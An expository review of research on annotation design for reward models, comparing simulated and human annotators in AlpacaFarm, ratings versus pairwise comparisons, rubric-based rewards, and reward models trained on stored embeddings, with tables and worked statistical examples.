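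| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (not trained in the study) | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT (not trained in the study) | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 sampling | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Imitating best-of-n picks | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations (starting point) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
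| Imitating the chosen answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 (not trained in the study) | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA before fine-tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. Four of the ten systems make a high correlation easier to get, because the researchers didn't train them and most of them are far better or far worse than the rest. Without those four, the correlation is 0.94. Of the remaining six, two learned only from demonstrations and four learned from feedback. The simulator put the four that learned from feedback in the right order, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

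The simulator picked the same winner as people in 43 of 45 pairs of systems, including 14 of the 15 pairs among the six trained models. One mismatch was between the two models trained on demonstrations. People preferred the one trained on 10,000 demonstrations by 3.6 points, while the simulator put the one trained on 52,000 ahead by 2.5 points. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so both gaps could be due to chance.

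The other mismatch is harder to put down to chance. ChatGPT scored 14.6 points above the PPO model with the simulator but 2.2 points below it with people, though its answers were the same in both cases. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators favour text from their own underlying model, and nine of the 13 ran on ChatGPT or GPT-4, the two systems whose simulated scores most exceeded their human ones. ChatGPT was also instructed to keep its answers short, which lost it votes from annotators who like long ones. Dubois and colleagues don't regard either mismatch as a major mistake, and neither affects the choice between methods that learn from feedback.

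Two further methods did badly in simulation, so Dubois and colleagues never tried them with human feedback, and the check could not show whether the simulator had wrongly rejected them. They also found that good settings didn't carry over. With human labels, PPO needed a penalty of 0.02 for straying from the starting model, ten times the 0.002 it needed with simulated labels.

### Why the most agreeable annotator misled

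One of the GPT-4 prompts, used alone, agreed with people about as often as the whole pool did. It would have been a simpler and more consistent annotator, but it failed to reproduce an important result. With human labels, the win rate rose at first as the policy was optimized harder against the reward model, and then fell. The noisy pool reproduced this overoptimization. With GPT-4 as the only annotator, the win rate never fell, and best-of-1024 came out far ahead of PPO, whereas people preferred PPO.

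Two annotators can have the same agreement rate for different reasons. Suppose each differs from the human majority on 35 per cent of pairs. The first has consistent tastes of her own and would give the same answers again tomorrow. The second shares the majority's tastes but is careless. A reward model can learn the first annotator's tastes because they are consistent, and if she also judges the final policy, she will like the result. The second annotator's mistakes are random, so they cause accidental errors in the reward model, which a policy heavily optimized for high scores will exploit.

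GPT-4 was close to the first case, and it also judged the policies trained on its labels. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a single label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 10 per cent for GPT-4, 35 per cent for people, and 26 per cent for the pool without the flips or 43 per cent with them. They suspect that inconsistent human labels make the reward model worse, and that this partly explains the overoptimization.

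A further experiment tested the two sources of noise separately. In best-of-n sampling, the pool without flips showed no overoptimization, while GPT-4 with flips did, so random flips mattered more for overoptimization than having 13 annotators. But the simulator reproduces this behaviour partly because Dubois and colleagues chose the flip rate to produce it. They tried rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 per cent, and chose 25 because it was the smallest that led to overoptimization. The measured inconsistency of human annotators would have given them little basis for choosing a rate, since it lies almost midway between the pool's rates with and without flips.

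Uniform flips are also a crude model of human error. People mostly disagree about close calls, but the simulator distorts obvious choices the most, so an answer that everyone prefers still loses a quarter of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 75 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, so a reward model that fits these labels exactly cannot score two answers further apart than that. This limit may be one reason PPO needed such a different penalty.

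A simulator can rank methods well without producing a good model. People preferred the PPO model trained on the noisy pool's labels to Davinci003 43 per cent of the time, about the same as the starting model's 44 per cent. The figure was 50 per cent with GPT-4's labels and 55 per cent with human labels. A developer using AI labels to train a finished product should therefore prefer GPT-4, the consistent annotator, although it is a worse guide to the results of training on human feedback.

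### One kind of feedback throughout

Dubois and colleagues kept the cost of annotation equal by studying only methods that learn from pairwise choices, and left ratings and written comments to future work. In König and colleagues' terms, the treatment was the learning method, and the feedback design never changed. Every method received the same 10,000 labels, so any bias in the labels affected all the methods, and much of it could cancel in comparisons between them.

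That protection disappears when the designs themselves are compared. Simulated ratings and simulated choices contain different errors, and this difference becomes part of the measured difference between the designs. A correlation of 0.98 for learning methods is not evidence that the two kinds of errors are equally realistic. Testing that would require collecting both ratings and choices from humans and training a policy on each.

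The check also covered only policies from one seven-billion-parameter model, simple instructions with no follow-up questions, and annotators much more capable than the policies. A laboratory training the strongest model available has no stronger model to use as an annotator.

### How the wrong noise can favour ratings

Suppose answer A deserves a rating one point higher than answer B, and a researcher wants to know whether ratings or side-by-side comparisons identify the better answer more reliably. Human ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The error in the difference between two ratings therefore has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points, and A gets the higher rating with probability Φ(1 / 2.1) = 0.68, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When people see both answers side by side, the error in their judgment of the difference has a standard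 deviation of only 1.2 points, so they choose A with probability Φ(1 / 1.2) = 0.80, which makes comparisons the better design.

The researcher can't afford people, so she uses a language model. It rates steadily, with an error of 0.5 points, and puts A ahead 92 per cent of the time. Suppose it is just as accurate when it compares. She then borrows the 25 per cent flips from *AlpacaFarm* for the comparisons, but has no equivalent recipe for ratings and leaves them alone:

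| | A ahead by ratings | A ahead by comparison | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 80% | Comparisons |
| Simulator, flips on comparisons only | 92% | 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 71% | Ratings |
| Simulator, human-sized error on ratings too | 68% | 71% | Comparisons |

Adding noise to the ratings as well helps only if the researcher adds enough. The two designs tie when the total rating error is about 1.3 points, with ratings ahead below that level and comparisons ahead above it. Her choice of noise therefore determines which design wins before she trains a reward model.

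More data wouldn't correct the mistake. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, analysed how well n judgements can recover the quality of d items. With ratings whose errors have standard deviation σ, the best achievable average squared error per item is

error = d × σ² / n

Proven upper and lower bounds for comparisons also shrink in proportion to d / n. Extra judgements therefore help both designs at the same rate, and the better design depends on the noise in each. By this formula, cutting the rating error from 1.5 points to 0.5 makes each simulated rating as informative as nine human ones.

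People and models seem to err in opposite directions here. Shah and colleagues gave crowdworkers seven tasks, such as estimating ages or the distances between cities, and asked for either numbers or comparisons. In all seven, direct comparisons contained fewer errors than comparisons derived from people's numbers. For city distances, the error rate was 17 per cent for direct comparisons and 46 per cent for derived ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one.

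Language models often judge answers better when they score each one than when they choose between two. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, had ten models judge answers both ways and checked the results against human choices on three datasets. Scores agreed with people more often than pairwise choices did in all 28 comparisons they report. The gap was sometimes tiny, but on a harmlessness dataset GPT-4 agreed with people 79 per cent of the time when scoring and 56 per cent when choosing. The researchers averaged the pairwise results over both orders of presentation, so a model that favours the first answer would lose accuracy only in the pairwise format.

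In another experiment, reported in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answer that a model had judged worse, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35 per cent of the model's pairwise choices but only 9 per cent of the preferences implied by its scores. The scores may be more stable partly because they are too coarse to separate similar answers. On pairs designed to be equally good, the scores tied at least 84 per cent of the time, while pairwise comparisons produced a tie less than 8 per cent of the time. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. But a simulator built from the older models would have made ratings look better than they are with people.

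### How well newer models match people

For pairwise choices on everyday instructions, models now agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. On 300 pairs in *TaP* (2025), people agreed with each other close to 80 per cent of the time and with models about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Different models agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time. This is a problem for anyone rebuilding the *AlpacaFarm* pool, because most of its variety came from using different models. A pool of newer models would probably vary less than a group of people, even if the models came from many developers.

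Language models can fail to predict expert judgement. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), three language models did no better than chance at predicting which of two AI-generated hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. How well models match human annotators also depends on which people serve as the standard, and Dubois and colleagues used crowdworkers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares labels for texts from 14 published studies. In 11 of them, language models came closer to the human coders than crowdworkers did.

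Language models' ratings can match people's closely on average and still depend on how the researcher asks for them. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models rate the sentiment and toxicity of more than 1,000 sentences. The models' average rating differed from the human average by only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. The typical error on individual sentences was larger, at 0.37 points for sentiment and usually more than 0.5 for toxicity, where people also agreed less with each other. Changing the scale in the prompt could shift the models' average rating by up to 0.93 points, even after conversion back to seven points. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) likewise reports that models matched people best on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on one from 0 to 10.

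Language models' ratings of longer texts tend to bunch together. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, judge 232 conference submissions from their abstracts. Its ratings and a ranking built from its pairwise choices tracked reviewers' scores about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.41. But the ratings were 2.1 points too high on average, and 87 papers shared the top rating. The inflation alone would do little harm to a reward model, but the ties would harm it by hiding differences between good outputs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes the same bunching in ratings of chatbot answers and finds that a model's rating of the same answer varies from run to run.

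People seem to agree more on separate attributes than on overall quality. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters agreed on 92.3 per cent of attribute judgements and 62.1 per cent of overall preferences, though they judged only 23 selected cases and a few attributes for each. Language models that judged each item once agreed with each other almost equally often on attributes (76.5 per cent) and overall preferences (76.7 per cent). If the human figures hold more widely, simulating annotators with such models would miss an advantage that attribute scores have with real annotators.

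For step labels, whether human or AI labelling looks better depends on the test. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained one reward model on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues and another on labels from a language model with 72 billion parameters. The model trained on human labels scored ten points higher on ProcessBench, which tests the ability to find wrong steps, despite having less than a third as many training examples. But when the two models were used to pick the best of eight solutions, the one trained on AI labels was slightly ahead, at 65.3 to 64.9 per cent. The two sets of labels covered different solutions, so the labeller may not be the only cause of these differences. A researcher who used only the best-of-eight test would have concluded that the human labels added nothing.

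### Imitating disagreement and correcting bias

A simulator also has to reproduce how much people disagree, and on which items. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models what share of annotators would give each label, using data that included preferences between chatbot answers. On items that split people, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers came closer to the true shares than ordinary versions of the same models in only 18 per cent of comparisons. A model that reasons better may therefore be worse at simulating human noise. Asking for the share directly nearly always worked better than asking for a label many times and counting the answers. A simulator could use such estimates to put most of its noise on the pairs that people find hard, instead of flipping labels at a fixed rate.

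Bias needs a different remedy. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, point out that mixing a few human labels into a large set of AI labels does not generally remove the AI's bias. They use the human labels to measure the bias and subtract it:

corrected loss = loss on all AI labels − (loss on AI labels − loss on human labels, for pairs with both)

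Suppose a policy has a loss of 0.50 on the full set of AI labels. On the pairs that people also labelled, its loss is 0.48 with the AI labels and 0.60 with the human ones. The AI labels understate the loss by 0.12, so the corrected loss is 0.50 + 0.12 = 0.62. If the human labels are for answers from a different model, the method also reweights them.

Choosing which labels people check can also help. In *RLTHF* (2025), people corrected the 6 to 7 per cent of AI labels that a reward model identified as most in need of correction. The resulting policies beat those trained entirely on human labels. The same human effort applied to randomly chosen pairs worked less well.

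Neither study compares feedback designs, but a researcher could apply the same idea to each design by collecting a small human sample of every kind of feedback in the experiment. Dubois and colleagues paid $300 per 1,000 labels. If every kind of feedback cost the same, 1,000 human labels for each of six designs would cost $1,800. Having three people label each item, to measure their inconsistency as well as the simulator's bias, would raise that to $5,400.

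## Ratings and pairwise comparisons of text

People often judge more reliably when they compare two things than when they score each one, while language models are often more reliable when scoring. Neither finding shows which kind of feedback produces a better reward model. Two studies of text trained reward models on both kinds. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, used a seven-billion-parameter policy and found that the better kind of feedback depended on whether judges in the evaluation rated answers or compared them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used human labels and reward models ten times larger than that policy, and found almost no difference between the two kinds.

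### The same answers, rated and compared

Bansal and colleagues had Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 rated answers from 1 to 7, one at a time, and separately picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers gave it each pair in both orders and counted a choice that flipped with the order as "equal". Thirteen paid annotators rated 1,000 of the same answers, and 13 others compared those 1,000 in 500 pairs, where they could also answer "equal". Four people judged each answer or pair.

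To measure consistency, the researchers turned each pair of ratings into a verdict. If A has a 5 and B has a 4, the ratings favour A, and if both have a 5, the verdict is "equal". Then

consistency = share of pairs on which the ratings and the direct comparison give the same verdict

Ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4 per cent of pairs for people and 58 per cent for GPT-3.5. Most of these disagreements involve a tie:

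| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ordinary disagreement between annotators over close answers could account for much of the 59 per cent disagreement between ratings and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half a point wherever only one side said "equal", and found 62.7 per cent agreement. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agree 63.1 per cent of the time. The format probably still has some effect of its own, because each verdict in the second figure pools three people's judgments and so should be steadier than one person's.

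The annotators' written explanations suggest what that effect might be. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with a long list of rules, and both answers broke the rules. People who saw the answers separately checked each one against the list and rated them 4 and 2. Two of the three people who saw them side by side chose the lower-rated answer, one because the higher-rated one was "kind of boring in comparison".

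### Judges that favour their own format

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings, with squared error, and another on its comparisons, with the Bradley-Terry loss. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. Judges either compared each pick directly with Davinci003's answer or rated the two separately, and the answer with the higher rating counted as the winner.

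When people compared, the picks of the comparison-trained model won 45.1 per cent of the time and those of the ratings-trained model 39.2 per cent, against 33.9 per cent for a random Alpaca answer. When people rated, the ratings-trained model came out slightly ahead, with a gain of 5.0 points over the random answer to the other's 4.3. Further experiments, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, gave the same pattern:

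| What was tested | Lead when judges compare | Lead when judges rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64, human judges | Comparisons by 5.9 | Ratings by 0.7 |
| Best-of-64 with smaller reward models | Comparisons by 3.4 | Ratings by 5.7 |
| The same, with the ratings converted to pairs | Comparisons by 2.3 | Ratings by 4.0 |
| Alpaca fine-tuned on the best-of-64 picks | Comparisons by 1.3 | Ratings by 1.0 |

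With 553 instructions, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of up to 3 points, so no single gap is much larger than sampling error. All eight leads favor the design that shares the judge's format, but they aren't independent results because the experiments share instructions and some of the models. In the third row, both reward models used the same loss, so the advantage of matching the judge's format must come at least partly from the labels.

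GPT-3.5 also supplied all the training labels, so in the last three rows it was judging reward models trained on its own labels, in the same format it had used to give them. Only the first row avoids this problem, because its judges were human. They favoured comparisons in one format and saw practically no difference in the other. Only the last row has trained policies, and both of its gaps are small enough to be chance.

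An evaluation format can choose the winner even if no judge ever contradicts herself. Suppose policy X learned from ratings and policy Y from comparisons, and judges set both against the same reference answers on four prompts:

| Prompt | Ratings of reference, X, Y | X beside the reference | Y beside the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | Loses | Wins |
| 2 | 6, 6, 6 | Loses | Wins |
| 3 | 5, 6, 5 | Wins | Wins |
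| 4 | 5, 6, 4 | Wins | Loses |

If a tie counts as half a win, X has a win rate of 75 per cent by ratings and Y has 37.5 per cent. In direct comparisons, Y has 75 per cent and X has 50 per cent. Every answer rated higher than the reference also wins the direct comparison, and every answer rated lower loses it. The reversal comes entirely from answers that tie with the reference on ratings, because Y's win the direct comparison and X's lose it. A reward model trained on comparisons can learn the small differences that decide such pairs, but one trained on whole-number ratings cannot, because the ratings don't record them.

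If ratings and pairwise comparisons disagree, which to trust depends on the target setting. A chatbot user normally reads a single answer, which is closer to rating, while a customer choosing between two assistants compares them. In König and colleagues' terms, this is a question of construct validity. A researcher can partly avoid the problem by adding a test that uses neither format, such as checking whether the answers are correct.

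### A matched comparison at 70 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues argued that nobody had compared the two kinds of reward model on properly matched data. They wanted the same prompts and responses for both, good annotation, and labels collected in the form each model would use. They already had HelpSteer2, a public set of about 10,000 prompts with two responses each, which people had rated on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They added preferences that the annotators had given in the same task. Annotators had to choose the better response and say whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

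Three to five people usually judged each pair. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely or cancelled each other out. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training. All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

They tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. The plain version ignores the strength of the preference, m, which runs from 1 to 3. The second subtracts m as a margin, as the Llama 2 team did. The third, which they call scaled, multiplies the loss by m:

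loss = −m × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Scaling the loss by m = 3 is equivalent to training on a "much better" pair three times. If the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the scaled loss is 0.94, less than half the loss with a margin. If the rejected response scores 3 higher, the scaled loss is larger, at 9.15 compared with 6.00 for the loss with a margin.

They tested the reward models on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, which counts how often a model scores the better of two responses higher:

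| Reward model | RewardBench | Policies trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 | None |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | None |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 | None |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | None |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | None |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, starting from the helpfulness model | 93.7 | None |
| The same, extrapolated | 94.1 | PPO and REINFORCE |
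| Written comparison followed by a verdict | 88.1 | None |

The best regression model led the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch by 0.3 points on RewardBench. The benchmark has 2,985 tasks, so a score of 93 has a standard error of about half a point, not counting variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as the training uses everything the annotators recorded. Their table supports the second part of this conclusion, since the choice among Bradley-Terry losses moved the score by 1.2 points, four times the gap between the designs. A researcher who knew only the plain loss would have reported a 1.5-point lead for ratings.

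RewardBench also tests models on comparisons, which Bansal and colleagues' evidence suggests should favour a model trained on comparisons, so the tie is slightly better for ratings than it appears. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a similar result for approval labels. A reward model trained on single responses labelled positive or negative was only 3 per cent less accurate than one trained on pairs from the same dataset, even though the test consisted of pairs. This comparison also measured only accuracy.

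The written comparisons did worst. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to produce the annotators' explanations and then name the better response, and it scored 88.1. When they trained it to name the better response without the explanations, it scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues caution that the explanations followed no fixed structure and that there were only about 6,600 training tasks.

### The combined reward model and RLHF

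The two kinds of labels worked better together. Wang and colleagues first trained a model to predict helpfulness ratings, then continued training it on preferences with the scaled loss, which took it from 93.0 to 93.7. Training in the opposite order gave 92.2. They then moved the weights further in the direction they had already travelled:

new weights = ratings model + 1.52 × (combined model − ratings model)

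This brought the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

A control experiment suggests that the preferences contained information the ratings lacked. When the researchers derived the second-stage pairs from the helpfulness ratings instead, the score stayed at 92.9. This fits the labels, in which annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

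Wang and colleagues used only the extrapolated model for RLHF, training Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with PPO and, separately, with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions with GPT-4 as the judge, the starting model scored 55.7, the PPO policy 58.6 and the REINFORCE policy 85.0. Both policies used the same reward model, so the 26-point difference between them comes from the choice of algorithm. The result shows that the combined reward model can train a strong policy, but not that it trains a better one than a reward model based on ratings or preferences alone. That conclusion depends on the assumption that a higher RewardBench score leads to a better policy.

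The closest thing to a full comparison used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, without a reward model. Wang and colleagues ran it once with the annotators' preferences and once with pairs derived from helpfulness ratings. Training on the preferences gave higher scores, 52.8 against 47.7 on Arena Hard and 40.4 against 32.6 on AlpacaEval, a gap of more than three standard errors. This is good evidence against converting ratings into pairs, but not against ratings themselves, because the conversion discards the size of the ratings, which the regression models had used successfully. A second ablation, with PPO, is harder to interpret. PPO with an older reward model trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings scored 49.3 on Arena Hard, but that reward model was also built on an older Llama.

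The missing experiment, three REINFORCE runs with the best ratings model and three with the best preference model, would have been cheap by the standards of the project. Wang and colleagues estimate that a REINFORCE run takes 64 hours on an eight-GPU machine, or 512 GPU-hours. All six runs would take 3,072 GPU-hours and cost roughly 6,000 dollars at two dollars per GPU-hour, not counting any search for good settings.

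### What matching leaves open

Matching the prompts and responses removes the most obvious alternative explanation, that one reward model was trained on better ones. Bansal and colleagues also used the same responses for both designs, but they trained their reward models on unequal amounts of feedback, 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons. The ratings cost $150 to generate and the comparisons $600.

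Wang and colleagues had each annotator rate both responses on five scales and then state a preference, so their data can't show how much work either kind of label would take on its own. The number of labels doesn't measure that work either. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes that, in simulated control tasks, a person who gives equal numbers of ratings and comparisons has to assess twice as many items for the comparisons.

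Annotators were also likely to state a preference that fitted the ratings they had just given. The correlation between preferences and differences in helpfulness was 0.90. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and preferences from separate groups of people and found far less agreement. Their setup is closer to what a developer would do in practice, which is to choose one design and collect only ratings or only preferences.

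Quality control had a larger effect than the choice of design. The score of Wang and colleagues' combined model fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when they kept the pairs with widely scattered preferences, and to 92.3 when they also averaged all the annotations instead of the three most similar. Their filter requires several people to judge every pair, which multiplies the cost of annotation. It also removes the 22 per cent of pairs with no clear overall preference, and ratings and comparisons differ most on close pairs. A developer with one hurried annotator per pair might therefore see a larger gap between the designs, in either direction.

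The remaining doubts concern training. Wang and colleagues used one base model and reported one score per variant, the highest RewardBench result from three learning rates and up to four checkpoints. Each score is therefore the best of up to 12, selected on the test itself. They chose the extrapolation factor from nearly 30 further tries, which could explain part of extrapolation's 0.4-point gain. The plain Bradley-Terry loss did best at the highest learning rate they tried, so a higher one might have improved its score. Bansal and colleagues trained each reward model with three seeds, but on a much smaller model.

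### Policies trained on richer feedback

More recent studies have trained a policy for each design, but none has repeated the direct test of ratings against comparisons with human labels. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked whether annotators should also state how much better one answer is. They argue that a list of winners isn't enough to identify the best model. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt and model B has slightly nicer wording on two others. Most developers would want A, even though B wins two of the three prompts.

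They proved that no method using only the winners of comparisons can always choose the right model. Two developers may agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree on which prompt matters more. Their data are then identical, so any such method gives both the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better answer, in more than 25,000 comparisons. If w is the amount for replacing A with B, the loss is

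loss = (r(B) − r(A) − w)²

Asking annotators how much better one text is than another captures the size of the preference, as a rating does, but uses only the difference between the two scores, as the Bradley-Terry loss does. The annotators reported that giving an amount took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing the better text.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B with versions of DPO, training one policy on the amounts and another on the winners alone. The two policies effectively tied on held-out pairs, with the one trained on amounts favouring the better answer 51.6 per cent of the time and the one trained on winners 51.1 per cent. When the pairs were weighted by the amounts people had stated, the policy trained on amounts led by 56.7 to 52.8, but that weighting also favours this policy. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the weights, the lead was 49.0 to 46.0. On pairs that differed only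 in style, the policy trained on winners led by 66.7 to 55.6. As with Bansal and colleagues, the result depends on how one counts, but here there is a reason to prefer the weighted count, because the developer wants the model to get the important prompts right.

Other researchers have compared ratings with *rubrics*, which are checklists written for a particular prompt, such as "recommends a partial dose first". Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning with GPT-4o-mini as the annotator. For some policies it checked each criterion of a rubric separately, and the reward was the weighted share that the answer met. For others it gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10, with or without a rubric to consult. The researchers also varied whether a reference answer was available, either to the annotator or to the model that wrote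 the rubric. On 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, the policies trained on single scores did as follows:

| Annotator's guide | Without reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 with one. Comparing the weakest rating condition with the strongest rubric condition would have made the rubric's gain look like 12 points, but much of that comes from the reference answer. HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, which physicians wrote. In the main experiments, the relative gain over plain ratings was up to 31 per cent on HealthBench but only 7 per cent on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. The policies evaluated on the two tests were trained on different subjects, so the evaluation format may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, the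 smaller figure is a safer guide to what rubrics add.

Pairwise judgements are awkward to use in this kind of training because the algorithm needs a number for every answer. With 16 answers to a prompt, comparing every pair would take 120 judgements. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares one randomly chosen answer with each of the others, which takes 15. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes the alternative of having a judge score every answer against the same rubric, which puts the scores on a common scale.

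Jia, Yang and colleagues trained the same starting policy on the same prompts with three rewards. The policy averaged 68.4 across five benchmarks when trained with a conventional reward model, 69.4 when a language model scored single answers by rubric, and 71.3 when the same language model compared answers by rubric. The last two rewards differ only in the format of the judgement, so this is the cleanest test of ratings against comparisons with trained policies, though it used AI feedback and has no error margins. Most of the lead for comparisons came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2. On the other four, the averages were 74.6 for the conventional reward model, 74.4 for single scores and 75.6 for comparisons. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, the conventional reward model came first and comparisons last.

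## Reward models trained on frozen embeddings

Training each of Wang and colleagues' reward models dozens of times would show whether the 0.3-point gap between ratings and comparisons was due to chance, but few researchers can afford that. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that reward-model research should instead use tiny models trained on stored embeddings. These models need no GPU, so almost anyone can run thousands of repeats.

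### Embed once, train many times

The method works as follows:

1. A language model writes 10 responses to each of 40,000 training prompts and 500 responses to each of 2,000 test prompts.
2. Gemma 2B, a small open language model, reads every response with its prompt, and the researcher stores its embedding of the text, a list of 2,048 numbers.
3. A gold reward model scores every response, and the researcher stores the scores.
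4. A program picks pairs of training responses and names a winner from the gold scores, with some errors to imitate people.
5. A small network with fewer than 0.6 million parameters learns to score responses from their embeddings.
6. The network picks the best of the 500 responses to each test prompt, and the researcher looks up the gold scores of its picks.

Writing, embedding and scoring the responses takes GPUs, but one group can do it once and share the results. Anyone who wants to try a new way of choosing or labelling pairs then repeats only the last three steps. Sun and colleagues timed training on 10,000 samples and evaluation on 4,000:

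| Reward model | CPU | Tesla V100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (many small decision trees) on embeddings | 8 seconds | Not reported |
| Three-layer network on embeddings | 28 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | Over 2 hours | 879 seconds |
| Gemma 2B, fine-tuned through a small set of added weights | Not reported | 4,755 seconds |

At these speeds, training the 72 reward models in the earlier six-design example would take 34 minutes on a CPU, compared with 95 GPU-hours for fine-tuning Gemma 2B. Testing is also faster. For three language models and two datasets, best-of-500 sampling on 2,000 prompts requires scoring 6 million responses. This takes a two-billion-parameter reward model more than 100 GPU-hours, but with stored embeddings, each of the six tests typically finishes within a minute.

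As a demonstration, Sun and colleagues repeated earlier research which had found that averaging the scores of several reward models reduces overoptimization. They trained ensembles of ten models in 240 conditions, five times each, for a total of 12,000 models. This took 22 hours on one machine with 128 processor cores. The ensembles again did better than single models, though the gain shrank when only about 5 per cent of the labels were wrong. The results from small models therefore matched those from large ones, but this was an easy test because averaging helps almost any noisy predictor.

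### Putting outputs in the right order

Three of the same researchers had already used the method to study annotation. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, start from the observation that a reward model need not get the scores right if it gets their order right. They call this *order consistency*. Writing r for true quality and r̂ for the learned score, it requires that for any two outputs of different quality

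(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) × (r(A) − r(B)) > 0

If three answers have true values of 1, 2 and 5, a reward model that scores them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 will still pick the best one in best-of-n sampling, but reinforcement learning is also affected by the size of the gaps between scores.

Nobody observes true quality, so a researcher can only measure how often the reward model agrees with the annotators' labels. Sun and colleagues proved a link between the two. If the model disagrees with the labels on at most a share δ × ε of pairs, with ε below 0.15, it orders at least this share of pairs correctly:

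1 − 4ε − δ − κ

Here κ is the share of pairs on which annotators are less reliable than the proof requires. The guarantee is very weak in practice, because even a perfect reward model disagrees with every wrong label. If 5 per cent of labels are wrong, δ × ε must be at least 0.05, and no choice of δ and ε brings the guaranteed share above 11 per cent, while guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Support for order consistency as a training goal therefore has to come from experiments.

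### Training on winners and losers separately

The Bradley-Terry loss looks at two responses together. If only order matters, a simpler method might do. Sun and colleagues labelled every winner "good" and every loser "bad", forgot which responses had been paired, and trained an ordinary classifier:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen)) − log(1 − σ(r(rejected)))

If the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.31 and the classification loss is 1.44. If they score 0.5 and −0.5, the Bradley-Terry loss is still 0.31, but the classification loss falls to 0.95 because the scores lie on opposite sides of zero. Classification loses some information because it treats a decent response that lost to a brilliant one as bad, but it works with any standard classifier, including LightGBM.

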